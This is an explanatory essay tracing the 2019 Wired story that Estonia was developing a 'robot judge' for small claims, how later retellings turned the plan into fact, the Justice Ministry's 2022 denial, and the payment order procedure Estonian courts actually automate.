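# The 2019 "robot judge" story about Estonia and the Justice Ministry's denial

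## What was reported in March 2019

On 25 March 2019 the American technology magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge", software that would decide small court disputes in place of a human judge. The story spread worldwide. In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* and wrote that no such project had existed.

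### A digital state and its kratts

Estonia is well known for digital government despite having only about 1.3 million inhabitants. It describes itself as "the world's most advanced digital society", according to the AI Justice Atlas (2026), an Oxford survey of AI in justice systems. Its digital reforms began in the 1990s. The state brought the internet into schools, moved tax filing online and let people prove their identity through their bank's website. Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, told the trade publication FST Government that by 2019 more than 80 per cent of citizens used some electronic service each month.

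The Estonian word for a practical AI application, especially in government, is *kratt*, after a creature from folklore. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes the creature as a servant built from hay or old household objects, which needed watching so that it did not go idle. It comes to life once the devil has received three drops of blood, according to *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020), by Supreme Court judge Ivo Pilving and Justice Ministry adviser Monika Mikiver. Pilving and Mikiver caution that much of what passes for AI in e-government is simpler automation, in which a computer applies rules that people wrote. Estonia's land-tax statements work this way. Machine learning software instead adjusts its own settings to fit past data, and even its makers may be unable to explain a particular result.

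When the *Wired* article appeared, the government's kratt programme was still in draft. An expert group under Siim Sikkut, a senior IT official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, had until April 2019 to finish its work, according to the Government Office's announcement, *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy*. The group presented its proposals in May, according to the OECD's register of national AI policies. They were fairly modest. The group wanted to build basic skills and encourage wide testing first, and set specific long-term goals later. In early June, when a government council approved the action plan, Estonian World, an English-language news site, put the number of kratts at 16. The Cabinet adopted the strategy on 25 July, committing at least €10 million for 2019 to 2021.

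The European Commission's *Digital Government Factsheets Estonia 2019* (2019) lists Velsberg as Government Chief Data Officer, and he was the first person in the post, according to GovInsider's *Estonia's Chief Data Officer plans an AI-powered government*. The government had hired him in the summer of 2018. He was 28 and still working on a doctorate about AI at Umeå University in Sweden. His responsibilities included data quality, open data and the spread of AI across ministries. He told FST Government that AI uses in the public sector had risen from three or four to 23 in a year, and he hoped for at least 50 by the next year.

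Velsberg told GovInsider that his office helped to think projects through and paid for them, while private companies built these systems. He has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute. ITAPA's *Ott Velsberg*, a short profile by a Slovak conference organiser, credits his tenure with growth to more than 180 AI solutions.

### The article as the legal press retold it

This account of the *Wired* article relies on two retellings in the legal press rather than the article itself. The Canadian litigation lawyer Tara Vasdani published the first, *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* (Vasdani, 2019), in Law360 Canada on 10 April 2019. The second comes from Legal Cheek, a British legal news site that credits *Wired* for its facts. Their agreement is good evidence of what the article contained, but it does little to show that the article was true, because neither retelling shows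 signs of fresh reporting in Estonia.

According to both accounts, the Justice Ministry had asked Velsberg to help design a system that could rule on disputes worth less than €7,000. Both sides would upload their documents and other relevant information to a court platform. The AI would then issue a decision, which either party could appeal to a human judge. Work would start later in 2019 with contract disputes. Officials hoped to clear a backlog and give judges more time for harder cases.

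The retellings differ slightly on timing. Vasdani wrote that the project was "set to launch later this year". Legal Cheek said it was still at an early stage and would "likely" begin that year with a pilot.

Even by the article's own account, very little of this existed beyond a request and an official to receive it. The pilot was only planned, and Vasdani introduces the platform, the machine's ruling and the appeal with the words "in concept". Neither retelling names a court that would host the pilot, a company that would build the software, a budget, or a law that would give a computer's ruling legal force. Neither explains whether the system would follow written rules or learn from past judgments. In these retellings, the article falls well short of showing that Estonia had a robot judge.

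The sourcing was also thin. Neither retelling names anyone at the Justice Ministry, which had supposedly made the request. The named official is Velsberg, whose post was government-wide. Legal Cheek quotes his general remarks about administration, on keeping government "as lean as possible" and on AI making up for a smaller civil service. Vasdani's quotation from President Kersti Kaljulaid is not about courts either. She had told a conference in Tallinn that AI would let people specialise in human warmth, provided it was safe.

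GovInsider interviewed Velsberg separately at a conference in Edinburgh and reported that "in the future" he planned to work with the Justice Ministry on algorithms to "help adjudicate" small claims below $8,000. The sum is close to €7,000, so this is probably the same idea. In this account, however, the plan is Velsberg's rather than the ministry's, work has not begun, and "help adjudicate" could mean anything from sorting documents to writing the judgment. The sentence is GovInsider's paraphrase, and the interview is undated, so the earlier publicity may have influenced it. Velsberg did not mention a robot judge when he discussed his priorities with FST Government later in 2019, but the interviewer had not asked about courts, so the omission is only weak evidence.

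### Contested claims and undisputed debts

The ambition of the reported system depends on which cases it would decide, because "small claims" covers two kinds of work that have little in common except the size of the sum.

Suppose a telephone company bills a customer €180 and she does not pay. The company applies to the court, the court notifies her, and she does not object. With no dispute to resolve, the court can order her to pay once it has checked that it has jurisdiction, that the application is in order and that the notice reached her. Notice is especially important because the court treats her silence as acceptance, and she cannot accept a claim she never received. Estonia has a separate fast route for such debts, the payment order procedure, which it has run in semi-automated form since 2006, according to Härmand (2023), in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*.

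A contested small claim is more like the one that the software company Net Group invented for the Supreme Court of Estonia's *Yearbook of Estonian Courts 2019*. In that example, Jüri Tamm takes his Volkswagen to a garage for a service. The next day the engine stalls, and another mechanic finds no oil in it. Tamm claims €3,200 for a new engine and €1,500 for his time and distress. The garage replies that the claim is unfounded and, in any case, too late.

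The €4,700 claim would have fallen under the reported €7,000 limit. To decide it, someone has to establish whether the garage broke its contract, whether the breach caused the damage, whether the garage could have foreseen the loss, and whether the time limit has run out. Tamm also wants an expert to confirm the garage's mistake. Net Group imagined software that would check registers, find the relevant passages in the documents and set out the legal conditions as a checklist for the people in the court to answer.

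Villu Kõve (2020), the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, made a similar distinction in a speech to the country's judges on 14 February 2020. He did not rule out AI handling some standard matters from start to finish where the law leaves no discretion, with a human stepping in only for disputes or appeals. He said this was already the practice for speed-camera fines and partly for payment orders. He saw contested cases differently, because at a hearing the parties can explain themselves and sometimes drop a demand, concede one or settle, and the judge may learn something from a witness's face and posture. He called the robot judge "a scenario for the distant future".

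Kõve's argument from hearings has a weakness. Only about 14.4 per cent of the civil matters that Estonia's county courts resolved in 2019 went through a hearing, according to figures compiled by Külli Luha, a Justice Ministry analyst. In the rest, the judge never saw a witness. The figures include many cases that nobody seriously contested, but the main obstacle to a robot judge still seems to have been weighing conflicting evidence, on paper as much as in person. In 2020 Pilving and Mikiver thought it naive to expect software to understand legal texts soon, a forecast that language models have since made look dated. Kõve also argued that a judge must sometimes depart from earlier practice or make an exception, and that argument does not depend on whether software can understand legal texts.

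Ordinary usage does not clearly separate the two kinds of case. Härmand, a county court judge, writes of "payment orders for small claims", and the AI Justice Atlas describes a semi-automated procedure for small claims of up to €8,000. Both mean the payment order procedure. The reported subject of the pilot, "contract disputes", is also ambiguous, since an unpaid loan and a botched engine service both arise from contracts. The rest of the reported design is less ambiguous, because a case in which both sides upload documents and the AI then rules between them is a contested one. A machine that decided such cases would have been new for Estonia, whereas one that issued orders for unopposed debts would have extended what the courts already did.

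### Why the story was plausible

Estonian agencies were already letting computers make decisions with legal effect. A 2018 report on Estonia for ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, describes tax software that fulfilled low-risk VAT claims automatically and a system in the city of Tartu that assigned children to schools by their registered address. Pilving and Mikiver note that in 2019 the law began to authorise automated administrative decisions in taxation, environmental charges and unemployment insurance. A foreign journalist might well have seen automated court decisions as the next step.

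The courts also had a motive. Net Group wrote in the yearbook that the number of civil matters had doubled in twenty years while the number of judges had stayed the same, and that most of the increase came from simpler debt claims. Kõve said that 234 of the 242 judges' posts were filled and warned that 75 judges would gain the right to retire within five years. He expected no budget relief because the Justice Ministry had indicated that extra money for the courts was unlikely in the coming years.

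Luha's figures for 2019 show the pressure building:

| County courts, 2019 | Number | Change from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil matters received | 32,668 | +11.7% |
| Payment order matters received | 39,423 | +14.9% |
| Civil matters resolved | 31,114 | not given |

The number of cases about contracts and other obligations had grown by about 20 per cent over the preceding years, and the largest group of these concerned loan and credit agreements. At Harju County Court, which serves the capital, each judge who handled civil cases received an average of 417 civil cases.

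"Backlog" is still a strong word for Estonia's problem, which had more to do with the number of cases than with long delays. The county courts took in about 1,550 more civil matters than they resolved, but the matters they finished had taken 95 days on average. Vasdani saw a parallel with Canada, where litigants in one part of Ontario had to wait eight months just to get a longer family-law hearing.

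The volume of cases also suggests that Estonia was not planning a robot judge. Payment orders made up more than half of the combined intake and were growing faster than the rest. If the aim was to save judges' time, the obvious candidates for automation were simple debts, where nobody needs to decide whom to believe. The workload explains why Estonian officials would want more automation in the courts, but not why they would begin with the cases that are hardest to automate.

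Estonian judges nonetheless took the idea of AI in the courts seriously and discussed it in public. The Supreme Court of Estonia announced in *Homne kohtunike täiskogu keskendub digitaalsetele lahendustele kohtumenetluses* (2020) that the judges' annual assembly would discuss how far AI could help to administer justice. Sikkut was to speak about kratts, and the president of the Tallinn Circuit Court about using them to predict judgments. Nele Parrest, a Supreme Court justice, opened the 2019 yearbook with the image of a robot holding a gavel. She wrote that AI would "probably not" replace human judges one day, because people did not trust a machine in that role. But she allowed that in some areas people might eventually have the right to appeal from an AI judge to a human one, which is close to the arrangement in the *Wired* story.

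Net Group went further in the same volume, suggesting that Estonians keep thinking about whether an AI judge could decide some matters independently under limited conditions. It proposed maintenance payments, quick loans and airline compensation as areas for a system like the payment order procedure. In the same passage, it mentioned the *Wired* report that Estonia was working on an AI judge, without correcting it.

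## How the story spread and changed, 2019 to early 2022

Net Group mentioned the *Wired* story in the Estonian courts' yearbook and said the news had drawn a response around the world. Twenty texts that repeat the claim, including Net Group's, give some idea of how the story spread. They appeared in places ranging from a local Italian news site to an American law review. They are a small sample of what is easy to find and do not measure the coverage as a whole. Nine are undated, so their place in the sequence is partly guesswork.

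### The first weeks

An Italian version appeared three days after the original. In VareseNews' *L'intelligenza artificiale entra in tribunale* (2019), Riccardo Saporiti credited *Wired* and wrote that none of the algorithm had been written yet. But he also wrote that the justice minister, Urmas Reinsalu, had asked Velsberg for it, while the English-language retellings mention only the ministry or its officials. Saporiti cited no document or interview with Reinsalu, and he may simply have looked up who ran the ministry. He also wrote that the software should be ready by the end of the year, whereas Vasdani and Legal Cheek said a pilot would start that year.

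The next day, Bournemouth University's short blog post *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019) left out the ministry and presented Velsberg as the driving force. It listed the AI judge with two systems that were already running: software that checks satellite images of hay fields and software that matches unemployed people to jobs. It called the judge Estonia's "latest ambitious project", which gave readers little reason to think that it did not yet exist.

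*Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, Tangermann's article for the American technology site Futurism, described the project in three different ways. Tangermann wrote that the ministry had "officially asked" Velsberg to design the system. In the picture caption the ministry was "officially designing" it, and in the headline Estonia was building it. Tangermann credited *Wired* but left out the caveat that the project was at an early stage. "Officially" suggests a decree or a contract, but the article mentions neither.

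Other writers who worked from the same report kept its caveat that the project was at an early stage. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that Estonia was "hoping to launch" a robot judge that would decide cases "once designed". Legal Cheek also kept the caveat, although its headline said Estonia was building a robot judge.

By April, coverage was describing the request as an assignment. Illinois Lawyer Now's *AI Judges* (2019) said that Velsberg and his team were "tasked with creating" the robot judge. Vasdani wrote that Estonia was "set to introduce" it, and took the request and a new Canadian directive on automated decisions as further signs that governments and courts were turning to AI. On 9 May the court-filing company One Legal published *The rise of AI in the legal industry*, which credited *Wired* and presented a pilot for one type of dispute as a general launch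 of "robo-judges, planned for introduction later in 2019".

### The writers who quoted or interviewed Velsberg

Only three of the twenty texts show signs of contact with people in Estonia. All three involve Velsberg, the official at the centre of the original story, so they are not fully independent of it.

The first came from Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. In *The Estonian government has an AI which will tell you*, Palmer (2019) found Velsberg "a little shaken" by the *Wired* article and the coverage that followed. A search for his name now produced page after page of stories about the robot judge. He told Palmer he had realised that people outside Estonia worried far more about AI than Estonians did.

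Velsberg attributed his discomfort with the story to the public reaction. His discomfort may have been about the story's accuracy, but Palmer did not report that Velsberg called it wrong. Palmer still described the robot judge as Velsberg's plan, citing *Wired*. The interview's other project involving courts was a much more modest one to replace court stenographers with language software. Velsberg also said of the government's use of AI that "we are not getting rid of people".

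Nine days later the Romanian newspaper Libertatea made much stronger claims. Its headline, *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!* (Archip, 2019), announced a visit to the home of the world's first robot judge. The newspaper also claimed in the headline that AI already settles the simplest civil cases in Estonia and that people contest only 10 per cent of them. It interviewed Velsberg, the judge Kai Härmand and the legal scholar Tanel Kerikmäe.

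The 10 per cent figure is puzzling because the system does not exist, so nobody could have counted objections to its rulings. The payment order procedure would explain the figure, since a debtor could stop it by objecting. If the figure came from there, Archip had found a real Estonian procedure and given it the name of the imagined system.

The most informative quotations appeared on 26 July in *Estonia* (Cowan, 2019), an article in the Robotics Law Journal. Velsberg told Cowan that officials had completed a "pre-analysis", but the project itself had "yet to kick off". He said the discussion so far was that "we start with payment procedures" and later extend AI rulings to larger sums if people trusted them. He did not want to rely on machine learning alone, because changes in the law can make the training data useless. Anyone unhappy with a ruling could challenge it.

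The quotations in Cowan's article probably date from the spring. Much of the article closely follows the March report, down to the pilot on contract disputes, and Cowan does not say when or where Velsberg made the new remarks. The article gives the number of government AI systems as 13 in one place and 16 in another. It also describes the national AI strategy as due "in the coming weeks", although the Cabinet had adopted it the day before publication.

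If they are accurate, they are the best evidence in the sample that somebody in government was discussing AI rulings and that *Wired* had not invented the idea. They also suggest a smaller first step, because payment procedures deal with undisputed debts. A system that weighed two sides' evidence would have come later, if at all.

### How the plan became a fact

Legal scholars picked up the story the same year. Crootof (2019) opened *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, a piece for the Columbia Law Review's online forum, by saying that an Estonian team "is designing" an AI to adjudicate claims of €7,000 or less. The first two footnotes both cite *Wired*. The sentence accurately reflects the magazine's report, but the piece appeared on 20 November, eight months later, and still used the present tense.

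AlgorithmWatch's 2020 report on Estonia also repeated that the ministry had "officially requested" a robot judge, citing *Wired*, and added that the project was "still in progress". The same passage describes rulings that would be legally binding and then calls the system an aid to the courts, "not a standalone solution". It also says the economics ministry was considering legal status for robot judges, although Velsberg had told Palmer in June 2019 that Estonia had decided against a separate law of that kind. Because the report was a watchdog's survey of automation across Estonian government, a reader would reasonably have assumed the entry had been checked.

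The clearest example of the plan being reported as fact is in Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI*, an undated essay that mentions events of December 2019. It says that a $5,000 dispute with a landlord would go before a human judge almost anywhere "except Estonia", where the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software over the course of 2019. The essay cites no source and later calls the same system a "proposal". The March report had promised a pilot later in 2019, and a writer looking back from the following year may have wrongly assumed that it had taken place.

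The essay also quotes Velsberg as wanting to "eliminate the human element", again without a source. The quotation is hard to reconcile with what he told Palmer.

Several undated texts changed other parts of the story. *I, Lawyer*, by the international law firm Freshfields, says the Estonian government "announced recently" that it was building the judge, but cites no announcement. In the Dutch legal press, Engelfriet described a digital court that would decide cases fully automatically. *Can a robot judge make a fair verdict?*, a Los Angeles public radio item from LAist, says the team was designing a robot judge and also hoping to use AI on the case backlog. The other accounts treat these as one project, in which the robot judge was meant to clear the backlog.

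Some of these writers also described how the AI would work, which the early retellings had not specified. Freshfields wrote that people would program the AI with the relevant legal criteria. AlgorithmWatch described a combination of programmed rules and "previous training". The Harvard essay warned that AI judges would learn from past cases and repeat their prejudices. Each version is a reasonable guess about how such software might work, but a reader could conclude that Estonia had chosen that design.

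The most garbled version, an undated contributor post on HackerNoon titled *Artificial Intelligence on Making Court Decisions*, shows how far the details could drift once writers stopped naming their source. It changes the small civil claims into minor crimes with damage below €7,000 and describes an AI that decides whether the accused is guilty. It also reports plans to connect the robot to "13 other public service institutions". That number probably comes from the 13 uses of AI that Estonia had at the time of the *Wired* report, a figure that IAPP's summary gives correctly. The post may be later than early 2022, and few lawyers are likely to have relied on it.

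### Twenty texts and one article

Ten of the twenty texts name *Wired* as a source for the robot judge: VareseNews, Bournemouth University, Futurism, IAPP, Legal Cheek, One Legal, Palmer, Crootof, AlgorithmWatch and Net Group. Of these, only Palmer also shows signs of having spoken to anyone in Estonia. Another eight texts repeat at least some of the same details and show no sign of reporting in Estonia. Most of these eight almost certainly draw on the *Wired* article, directly or through another retelling, because they share its euro limit or the dollar equivalent, its young data officer or its appeal to a human judge. MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour* gives too little detail about Estonia to be sure. The remaining two texts are Archip's and Cowan's.

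So at least nine of the texts (the ten that name *Wired*, excluding Palmer's), and probably about seventeen, add nothing to the evidence that Estonia was building a robot judge. If a magazine report of this kind has a one-in-five chance of being seriously wrong, and a second reporter checks the story independently, the chance that both are wrong is one in 25. When later writers only copy the first report, the chance stays at one in five, however many copies there are.

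Someone who looked into the story in 2020 would have found it in a law review, a watchdog's report, a big law firm's blog and the yearbook of the Estonian courts, and might fairly have concluded that four institutions had confirmed it. The yearbook was probably the most misleading, since readers might expect an Estonian court publication to correct a false story about Estonian courts. Net Group had only repeated the story.

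Copying was not always careless. Law professors do not normally check an opening example with a foreign ministry, and a footnote citing a well-known magazine is an honest way to show where the example came from. Crootof's readers could trace the claim in seconds, unlike Freshfields' readers.

### Arguments that did not need the project

Much of what these writers said about law does not depend on Estonia having planned a robot judge. Crootof was concerned with American common law, in which judges develop the rules case by case. She argued that turning a rule into software makes it harder to change, because changing the law then also means changing the system. Courts that already lean towards precedent would adapt even more slowly, and could lose legitimacy as a result. She used Estonia to illustrate one possible set-up, in which an AI decides first and a human hears the appeal. Without Estonia,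 her claim that such systems were "proliferating" loses one example, but her reasoning about why rules would become harder to change is unaffected.

Nearly every retelling presented the right of appeal as the safeguard, but Freshfields pointed out that frequent appeals could wipe out the savings. If a human judge cannot tell whether the algorithm reasoned correctly, the appeal becomes a retrial. Louis Degabriele, president of Malta's Chamber of Advocates, likewise told MaltaToday that the courts' work would double if most first rulings went to appeal. He still thought debt claims were a good place to start, because a debtor has a limited number of possible defences.

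MaltaToday did its own interviews, all of them in Malta. Justice Minister Owen Bonnici did not rule out robot judges, but wanted a legal basis, proper testing and supervision, and a system that considered each case on its merits. Angelo Dalli, an AI entrepreneur, said such a system would have to explain its decisions in detail and refer to the laws it had applied. He doubted that AI could cope well with ambiguous laws, and noted that the ambiguity often gives human judges useful leeway. These conditions are sensible for any country considering the idea, whether or not Estonia had a working system.

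### Doubts before February 2022

A search in English and Estonian found no correction of the story from before the ministry's denial in February 2022. The Estonian search was weak, because it found no Estonian newspaper articles even though at least one relevant article existed. AlgorithmWatch's reference list includes a 2019 piece by Jan-Matthias Mandri in the Estonian outlet Delfi Forte, whose headline translates roughly as "Judges get robot helpers" and adds that the state is looking for ways to use AI in the courts. Estonian readers may therefore have had a more modest version of the story from early on, in which robots would help judges rather than act as judges.

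Senior Estonian lawyers expressed doubts about the idea itself. Chief Justice Kõve had said a robot judge was in the distant future. Pilving and Mikiver compared the rash use of machine learning in public administration to governing by horoscope. Foreign readers could not have learned from either statement that the *Wired* report was wrong. Around 2021 the law firm NJORD still treated AI in Estonian courts as an open question in *Artificial intelligence as part of the court proceedings*, whose full title includes the question of whether it is "possible and necessary".

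## The Ministry's denial of February 2022 and its reception

The Estonian Ministry of Justice published its denial in English on 16 February 2022, almost three years after the *Wired* article. Maria-Elisa Tuulik, a public relations adviser, signed it. The ministry said it issued the denial because it had received a lot of questions about an "AI Judge".

### What the ministry denied

The ministry called the *Wired* article "misleading". It wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had a project of that kind "or even an ambition", and that the ministry itself was not developing an AI to replace the human judge in small claims or general court proceedings.

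The ministry's denial about its own work is easy to believe, because the 2019 retellings named no court, supplier or budget for the robot judge. Later evidence also supports it. The AI Justice Atlas quotes Viljar Peep, the ministry's project manager for judicial reform, as saying in July 2025 that tailor-made AI for legal work was "still at the very early stages".

The ministry's claim that the public sector had no such ambition is harder to accept. Velsberg was a public official, and the AI rulings he described to Cowan, first on payment procedures and later on larger sums, were an ambition even if nobody had approved them. The ministry may have meant only that no public body had adopted such an aim. If so, it was probably right but worded the denial too broadly.

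"Misleading" is also a milder word than "false". The ministry did not identify any sentence in the article as wrong, so the denial is compatible with the article having exaggerated something real.

### What the ministry said it was planning

Most of the statement concerns the ministry's actual plans. The ministry wanted court cases to run on data instead of paper or electronic files, and it hoped to automate steps in every type of proceeding, "including procedural decisions where possible". A procedural decision settles how a case moves forward, such as whether the court accepts a claim or how long the defendant has to reply. In a similar plan that Net Group outlined for the courts' yearbook, software would issue the ruling that opened a case, with a standard deadline filled in, once a judge had accepted the claim. Procedural decisions do not determine who is right, although a refusal to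 accept a claim can end a case.

The ministry also planned to automate the payment order procedure, which accounted for about half of all civil cases, and thought it could become "autonomous" in the future. This plan seems to be in tension with the denial, because many readers would call a system that issues enforceable orders by itself a robot judge. But it does not directly contradict the ministry's wording. The ministry said it was not trying to replace judges in contested cases, and fully automating payment orders would not do that, because court officials in a single department of one courthouse were handling them at the time.

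The ministry left open the possibility of using AI to assist judges and court officials. It had two machine learning projects under way, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise judgments.

### What the ministry left unexplained

The ministry did not mention Velsberg or any complaint to *Wired* in its statement. It also did not say whether anyone at the ministry had asked him for a system, what he had told *Wired*, or how the magazine came to publish a misleading account.

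The Ministry also gave no reason for waiting so long, although the subject had come up in Estonia well before 2022, in the courts' yearbook and in Chief Justice Kõve's *Presentation at Plenary of Judges* (2020), which he opened by greeting the justice minister. One guess is that officials saw no need for a public correction until the enquiries became a nuisance, which would fit the reason they gave for the denial. Another is that they were in no hurry to contradict a story that was good for Estonia's digital reputation.

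Searches in English and Estonian found no public response from Velsberg or *Wired* to the denial. *Wired* may have responded in an editor's note added to the original article, which such searches could easily miss.

### Where the story came from

The documents are consistent with three explanations: the report had no basis, Estonian officials had an early idea and dropped it, or someone exaggerated talk of automating payment orders into a story about a robot judge.

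The best evidence that the report had no basis is a speech by the minister whom VareseNews named as the source of the request. Reinsalu (2019), in *Justiitsminister Urmas Reinsalu ettekanne kohtunike täiskogul 08.02.2019*, addressed the country's judges about six weeks before the *Wired* article appeared. He discussed both the courts' workload and AI, so he could easily have mentioned a robot judge. To relieve the workload, he wanted to spread cases more evenly between courts, remove procedural bottlenecks, expand conciliation before trial and strengthen the judges' support staff. He also hoped to find money for two more judges at Harju County Court.

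Reinsalu treated AI as a source of new disputes for judges to decide. He expected that courts would soon have to rule on whether a robot's owner is liable after failing to update its software. He also acknowledged that the justice system still had far to go, since officials in criminal cases were typing some documents on a computer, printing and signing them, and scanning them back into the electronic file.

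Reinsalu's silence about a robot judge makes it unlikely that he had commissioned one as a flagship project, but officials could still have had a preliminary conversation about it. With an election approaching, he left at least one large question, on amending the constitution, to the next government, and he had little reason to announce something that nobody had yet designed.

Kõve's speech a year later provides similar evidence from the courts' side. In 2019 he had begun meeting regularly with Peep and other officials, in a group the ministry called the Judicial Development Panel, to look for ways to reduce the workload. One idea was to share the overloaded Harju court's minor debt disputes among judges across the country, who could presumably settle them in writing. The robot judge was supposed to take over this kind of case, but the panel was looking for more human judges to handle it.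 However, Kõve was not fully informed about every IT project. In the same speech, he complained that it was unclear who was developing a system for recording and transcribing hearings, or for whose benefit.

Together, the two speeches are strong evidence that no project had been approved, but weaker evidence that nobody had discussed the idea. Velsberg's reported remark about a completed "pre-analysis" is the main evidence that *Wired* had some basis for its story.

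That remark could also support the theory that officials had an early idea and later dropped it, though no document in this account records such a decision. Velsberg said payment procedures would come first, and they were still on the ministry's list in 2022. Only the later extension to larger sums had disappeared, and it may never have gone beyond discussion.

Tanel Kerikmäe, who directs the law department at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech), supports the payment order explanation. In an undated article that TalTech published before a conference in May 2023, he said that Estonia had no robot judge and that "we were talking about expedited order-for-payment proceedings". Kerikmäe had some direct experience of the story's spread, since Archip had interviewed him in 2019.

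His account is still weaker than it first appears, because he did not explain who "we" were and was speaking as an academic, not as a participant in any talks between Velsberg and the ministry. His details are also imprecise. He gave child benefit and parking fines as examples, and said that the decisions in such cases had already been made and that algorithms only sped up the payments. But in the payment order procedure, the order is itself the decision that makes the debt enforceable.

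Other evidence points in the same direction, however. Net Group called the payment order procedure the "trailblazer" in the passage that mentioned the *Wired* story. Kõve also included payment orders among the matters that AI might settle from beginning to end. He thought AI could in principle do all the preparatory work before the final judgment in other cases, but said that whether the judiciary wanted this was a separate question. Payment orders were the readiest example for Estonians discussing machines that decide cases, and a foreign reporter could easily have mistaken a conversation about them for one about small claims in general.

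Payment orders do not explain why *Wired* described the AI as ruling on contested cases. Velsberg may have presented such rulings as a later stage and *Wired* may have reported them as coming sooner, or the magazine may have misunderstood what kind of claim he meant.

The best explanation is therefore that the story grew out of exaggerated talk of payment orders, probably combined with some speculation by Velsberg about what might follow. The evidence that Estonia had no approved robot judge project is strong, but the evidence for how the mistake arose is only moderate because it rests heavily on Kerikmäe's recollection and on Cowan's undated quotations from Velsberg. The pre-analysis that Velsberg mentioned could settle how it arose. If it dealt with contested claims, a dropped idea would become the stronger explanation.

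### How later writers used the denial

Some later writers got the story right. In *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Cantero Gamito and Gentile (2023) wrote that hype about Estonia's digital courts had peaked with the news of "robo-judges". They reported that the ministry was not creating a robot judge, citing a paper by Pilving and linking to the ministry's statement. They sensibly left out the broader claim that Estonia had never had such an ambition, which is open to doubt.

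Cantero Gamito and Gentile based the brief on a workshop in Tartu in March 2023, where judges, academics and a ministry representative discussed AI in the courts. Some lower-court judges complained of recurrent glitches in the court information system and found paper more efficient. Kerikmäe told TalTech that judges thought the ministry was pushing them to digitalise too quickly. Neither text reports judges objecting to a plan to replace them, although judges who spoke so freely about faulty software would probably have objected to one.

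Baltic lawyers were still speculating about the robot judge in January 2025. The full title of *Robot Judge* (2025), an article by Ellex, a law firm with offices in the region, includes the question of whether the idea is science fiction or the near future.

The AI Justice Atlas, updated in March 2026, describes the courts carefully but quotes Kõve selectively. It includes his sentence about AI settling some issues "from beginning to end" but omits his conclusion, later in the same passage, that a robot judge was a scenario for the distant future. Readers who see only the quotation could take the chief justice for an enthusiast. The surrounding text should correct that impression, because it describes Estonia as cautious about AI in core judicial work and notes that judges will keep final responsibility under the courts' development plan for 2024 to 2030.

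A more serious distortion appeared in September 2025. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (Ogot, 2025) proposed eight levels through which people and organisations progress as they adopt AI, and tested the scheme on four cases, including the Estonian government. The level concerned with responsible use includes an "ethics gate", a check that an organisation must pass before it expands its use of AI. Citing the ministry's statement, Ogot gave the example of Estonia's "rejection of a proposed 'robot judge'", which he said had kept final discretion with humans.

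The ministry had written that there was no such project, and it gave no ethical reason for the absence of one. Ogot cites this statement as a rejection of the plan on moral grounds, which implies that the plan had existed. If officials did drop an early idea, "rejection" might be partly right, but the ministry's statement would still not support it.

Ogot says he used ChatGPT to develop the case studies from public information. The chatbot may have introduced the error, though a person skimming the statement could have made the same mistake. The error does limited damage to his model, because he drew the need for an ethics gate mainly from General Motors, whose robotaxi business had run into trouble with regulators. He used Estonia as an example of a government passing such a check, but the case does not show that.

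Ramadhan and Setiawati go further in the abstract of their Indonesian study, *Artificial Intelegent pada Sistem Peradilan*, writing that Estonia has developed a digital justice system that allows AI to handle minor cases, including low-value claims, and that this has reduced judges' workload. The study is undated but cites works from 2025, so it was written at least roughly three years after the denial.

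The body of the study contradicts its abstract. Ramadhan and Setiawati examine Estonia's Courts Act, under which only the courts may administer justice, and conclude that Estonian law reserves judging for humans. They find a legal basis for automated decisions only in social benefits. They also define an "AI judge" as a tool that makes non-binding recommendations to a human judge, which is much less than the abstract implies.

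Their description of the original plan shows how the confusion could arise. They write that the government once floated an AI judge for simple civil cases, and give traffic disputes and applications for social benefits as examples. Neither is a civil claim between two private parties. The robot judge did not exist, so they seem to have described automated decisions that Estonian agencies do make, much as Archip appears to have done with payment orders in 2019. Someone who read only the abstract would believe that Estonia had built the system.

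## What Estonian courts and agencies automate

Estonian courts do run a payment order procedure, which took effect on 1 January 2006. It covers money claims of up to €8,000, including interest and fees. A single department of Pärnu County Court, based in Haapsalu, handles applications from the whole country, according to the Estonian Courts' *Payment Orders Department* page.

In 2020 the county courts received 45,566 payment order applications and 33,658 civil matters, according to figures NJORD took from the courts' yearbook. These are separate counts, so payment orders made up about 58 per cent of the combined total. Some disputes may appear in both, because a payment order case can become an ordinary lawsuit if the debtor objects.

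### A €900 debt, step by step

Suppose a shop delivers a €900 sofa to Mari Saar and she does not pay. The shop could sue her, but a payment order is quicker and cheaper. To get one, the shop must apply through e-File, the state system for electronic court documents, and pay a state fee. The minimum fee became €65 when the ceiling for claims rose from €6,400 to €8,000, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*.

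The shop does not have to attach the invoice or the delivery note. A short description of the evidence it could produce in a lawsuit is enough, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the EU's guide to national court procedures.

The court has ten working days to decide on the application, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. It checks whether it has jurisdiction, whether the law allows the procedure for this kind of claim and whether the application meets the formal requirements, but not whether the sofa arrived. If the application passes, the court sends Saar a proposal to pay. The application can still fail if the court cannot deliver the proposal to her within a reasonable time.

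Saar has 15 days to object after receiving the proposal, or 30 if the court serves it abroad. EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi* reproduces the questions containing these limits, which Estonia's Supreme Court referred to the EU Court of Justice in 2026. She can object without giving reasons, and the case then moves to ordinary civil proceedings, where a judge can examine the evidence. If she loses there, she may have to pay much higher costs.

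If Saar neither pays nor objects, the court issues the order. Härmand explains that even an automatically generated payment order is a final decision under Estonian law, and the shop can have it enforced like a judgment.

### What the software does

The Code of Civil Procedure lets the court's information system make the order automatically, without a signature, if the system can also verify the conditions automatically. Nyman-Metcalf (2026) quotes the provision in a chapter on Estonia for the Italian Journal of Public Law. In Saar's case, a computer can easily check the conditions: the claim is below the ceiling, the file contains a date of service, 15 days have passed and nobody has objected.

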